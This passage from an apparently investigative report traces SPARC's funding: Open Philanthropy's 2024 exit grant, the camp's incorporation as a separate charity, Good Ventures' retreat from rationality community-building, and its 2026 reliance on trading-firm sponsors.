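Rose made a reasonable case for taking small numbers seriously. Few people do this kind of work, and Open Philanthropy expected a great deal from each of them, so something that even five respondents found meaningful seemed worth knowing about. A funder with those beliefs could think $350,000 a year well spent if SPARC produced one more good researcher every few summers. But the survey can't show whether SPARC produced any additional researchers. To find out, somebody would have to follow the students SPARC admitted and the applicants it nearly admitted, and compare how many from each group went into such work.

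## The 2024 exit grant and the sponsors since

Open Philanthropy intended its fourth grant to SPARC to be the last. In August 2024, as the two years of the previous grant ran out, it recommended $180,000 for general support and called this an "exit grant". It did not publish a reason for ending its support or set a period for the grant. Good Ventures lists the same payment. The grant brought Open Philanthropy's total for SPARC to $1,744,000.

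The exit grant was about half of what the 2022 grant had provided in an average year. SPARC now puts the cost of a camp at $100,000 to $150,000, so the exit grant could pay for one camp at the higher figure, with $30,000 left over, or for nearly two at the lower one.

### SPARC becomes its own charity

CFAR had received the three earlier grants on SPARC's behalf, but Open Philanthropy recorded this one under SPARC's own name. The new name reflected a legal change, as SPARC formed a company in July 2024 and then obtained 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. Civic Intelligence's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc* reproduces the company's first tax return, which starts on July 25. SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, the home page for that summer, gives the camp's dates as July 21 to 31, so the company was formed around the time of the camp.

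The return shows income of exactly $180,000 between July and December. The public copy withholds the donor's name, but the amount and timing suggest that this was almost certainly Open Philanthropy's exit grant. SPARC still held all of it on December 31, so the grant paid for none of the 2024 camp and was fully available for 2025. No trading firm gave the new company anything in those five months, though one could have paid CFAR instead.

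The return also shows no spending, although setting up a charity must cost something. SPARC used cash accounting, so unpaid bills would not appear, and somebody else may have paid the other costs. None of the three officers drew a salary. Zhang, the president, reported working two hours a week, and the treasurer, Xun David Yu, reported five. Unpaid officers did the new company's paperwork, whereas Open Philanthropy had paid for a logistics manager eight years earlier.

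Independence has a price, too. CFAR covered the camp's overspend in 2015, and a separate charity has no host to do that.

### Why the money stopped

In June 2024, two months before the exit grant, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, but it did not publish a list of the sub-causes.

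Good Ventures said the reason was its leaders' limited attention. It had added many new areas in a couple of years, each of which took up their time, and the work had "stretched us too thin". It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", meaning the grantees' work. It also wanted to concentrate on strategies on which its leaders felt "more bought in". These statements are compatible, since a donor can value a project without wanting to fund it, but the last one suggests that conviction mattered as well as time.

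Oliver Habryka, who had handled the Long-Term Future Fund's small grant to SPARC in 2021, later listed the areas he knew about, including "rationality community building". He said the policy worked like a blacklist, in that an organisation associated with one of these areas could seldom get money even for its other work. He named SPARC and ESPR among the organisations that had lost funding this way, and wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed the general rule to him.

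Habryka was well placed to know, but he also had strong reasons to prefer an explanation in which good projects lost their funding because of their associations. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and it lost funding too. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had recommended $2,960,000 over two years for Lightcone. He had also told Moskovitz publicly that he thought the overall effect of Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's giving was bad for the world.

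In the public discussion after the announcement, Moskovitz objected to readers who thought the decision was only about reputation. He wrote that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were all limited, and that he felt responsible for whatever his money made possible. He also openly criticized the rationality community. He thought its habit of considering ideas apart from their social context made room for views he did not want to support. He had first tried to make narrow cuts, but gave that up because his first impression of a grant poorly predicted whether he would later object to the results.

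Moskovitz's remarks support Habryka's account better than anything Habryka wrote, because Moskovitz was on the other side of the dispute. They show that Good Ventures made broad cuts and that the rationality community was one of its concerns. They do not mention SPARC, so the only support for the specific claim about the camp is Habryka's word and circumstantial evidence.

The circumstances fit this explanation, since the exit grant came two months after Good Ventures' announcement and went to a camp with "Applied Rationality" in its name that had spent more than a decade inside CFAR. But other explanations are possible. Open Philanthropy had given CFAR an exit grant in 2020, long before the announcement, so such grants can have ordinary causes. Open Philanthropy might simply have concluded that SPARC was no longer worth the money, which would fit Habryka's own doubts about the programme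 in 2021.

SPARC probably lost its main funder because of its association with the rationality community. If so, the exit is not evidence that the camp had failed, because Good Ventures could have made the same decision however good or bad the camp was.

Good Ventures has since relaxed its limits, though this may not have helped SPARC. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on whether digital minds matter morally. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-range future. Rationality work could conceivably be among those smaller areas, but Open Philanthropy did not mention it. When SPARC appealed for donations in 2026, it reported no new money from Open Philanthropy.

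### The 2026 budget and the trading firms

SPARC made that appeal on Manifund, a site where people publicly raise money for projects. SPARC estimated that the camp costs about $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students over 11 days, or $303 to $455 per student per day. The table compares these estimates with the actual spending in 2015, assuming 30 students in each case.

| | 2015 (spent) | 2026 (low estimate) | 2026 (high estimate) |
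|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $90,942 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Length of camp | 13 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| Cost per student | $3,031 | $3,333 | $5,000 |
| Cost per student per day | $233 | $303 | $455 |

Most of the apparent rise in cost is inflation. US consumer prices have risen by well over a third since 2015, so that year's camp would cost roughly $125,000 in today's money, which is the middle of SPARC's range. The camp is now two days shorter, so each day costs somewhat more in real terms.

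The 2022 grant averaged more than twice as much per year as the highest current estimate of what a camp costs. Unless SPARC spent the rest on other activities, it may have cut its costs sharply once it knew that Open Philanthropy would stop funding it.

For 2026 SPARC reported $120,000 from "quant sponsors", trading firms that use mathematical models and computers to buy and sell financial assets. That would cover the camp's whole cost at the low estimate and 80 per cent of it at the high one. It is several times the annual amount that SPARC hoped in 2016 to raise from companies.

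SPARC did not name the firms. It did mention several companies in describing the camp. A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets, a Hudson River Trading employee is on the staff, and guests have come from Citadel. These connections do not show that any of the three trading firms gave SPARC money. Anthropic and the payments company Stripe have also sent speakers, and nothing suggests that either of them pays for SPARC.

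The firms have published no reasons for their support. The obvious guess is recruitment, because they compete for people who are very good at mathematics, and SPARC gathers about 30 of them every summer. If so, the trading firms' interest in the students differs from Open Philanthropy's, since a trading firm would presumably be happy to see the students become traders. The two aims can conflict, although some people take well-paid jobs in finance to give the money away.

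There is little sign so far that the change of donors has affected the teaching. In the appeal, SPARC lists estimation, causal inference, "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" and agency, meaning the confidence to act on one's own plans. SPARC still teaches AI safety, which Open Philanthropy singled out in 2016, and the instructors for it have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train people to work in that field.

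SPARC does not mention effective altruism in the appeal. Its description of the 2024 camp, which went online before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal, did not mention it either and was about quantitative skills and clear thinking. The 2026 home page uses almost exactly the same words. SPARC had evidently settled on this public description while Open Philanthropy was still paying, so the omission was probably not an effort to suit new donors.

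SPARC wanted the money from the appeal to supplement students' own projects, both during the 2026 camp and afterwards, not to cover the camp's basic cost. Students at earlier camps had built a zip line to carry food between two buildings and folded what SPARC calls the largest origami dragon in the world. SPARC had also helped former students run mathematics competitions at their colleges and organise retreats for programmers and writers, and had helped international and lower-income alumni apply to American colleges.

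Manifund returns donors' pledges if a project misses its minimum or is not approved. SPARC was still collecting pledges towards its minimum, so it had not yet received any money from the appeal.

SPARC told donors that it would prefer not to have the trading firms as its only sponsors. It did not explain why, but its years of dependence on Open Philanthropy give it good reason. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, acknowledged when Good Ventures withdrew that such heavy reliance on one funder was a structural risk. Several trading firms are safer than a single foundation, since one can leave while the others stay. But they are all in the same business, and a bad year for the industry could lead them to cut their sponsorships at the same time.

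Losing instructors seems to be a greater risk to SPARC than losing funding. If the camp ever closes, the organisers expect the cause to be instructors moving on to other projects, which they don't foresee in the next few years. They have some incentive to make SPARC sound stable because they are asking for donations, but the $120,000 covers most of a camp, and instructors are harder to replace than a sponsor.

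### ESPR and Carina Initiatives

Habryka said that ESPR, which the Prague nonprofit FABRIC runs, had lost funding for the same reason. ESPR's *FAQ* for 2026 credits "a generous grant from Carina Initiatives" with keeping the programmes free, but doesn't give the grant's amount or date. FABRIC's other current camp is the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), whose *FAQs* address funding without naming a donor. Carina's grant may well cover both camps, since ESPR's answer refers to programmes in the plural.

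FABRIC has shrunk despite the grant. It lists four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two for 2026. The decline is consistent with a loss of income, but FABRIC gives no reason for it. One of the 2024 camps was the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a joint venture with SPARC that was supposed to alternate between Europe and the US. SPARC's share of WARP's cost might explain some of the gap between Open Philanthropy's $350,000 a year and the cost of a summer camp.

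Carina Initiatives is a philanthropic fund that wants to send "more kids from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology". It aims to build a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, and it thinks education must adapt much faster to advances in AI. Judging by its stated purpose, SPARC is a better fit for the fund than ESPR, because SPARC is an American camp for gifted young mathematicians.

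Carina could easily afford to fund a SPARC camp. According to ProPublica's *Carina Initiatives Inc*, the fund spent $11,878,226 on its charitable work in the year to November 2024 and ended the year with $31.1 million in assets. Even the high estimate of a camp's cost would be little more than 1 per cent of that year's charitable spending.

There is no sign, however, that Carina funds SPARC. Its description of its work names eight organisations that it funds or collaborates with, and SPARC is not one of them. This is weak evidence, because the list gives only examples and also omits FABRIC. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundations' grants from their tax filings, has a better list, and its 2023 grants from Carina include none to SPARC, CFAR or FABRIC. That list looks complete, because the grants add up to about $7.6 million, the same as the site's total for Carina's giving that year.

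However, Carina labelled two of the 2023 grants, worth about $1.1 million together, as fiscal sponsorship, so the money was for projects the list does not name. Granted AI also lists no grants after 2023, and Carina's support for ESPR could easily be more recent.

The best evidence is SPARC's appeal, which reports money only from trading firms and asks for help so that they will not be its sole sponsors. SPARC is unlikely to have written this if it already had a grant from Carina. It also could not simply apply for one, because Carina reports that it gives only to charities it has selected in advance.
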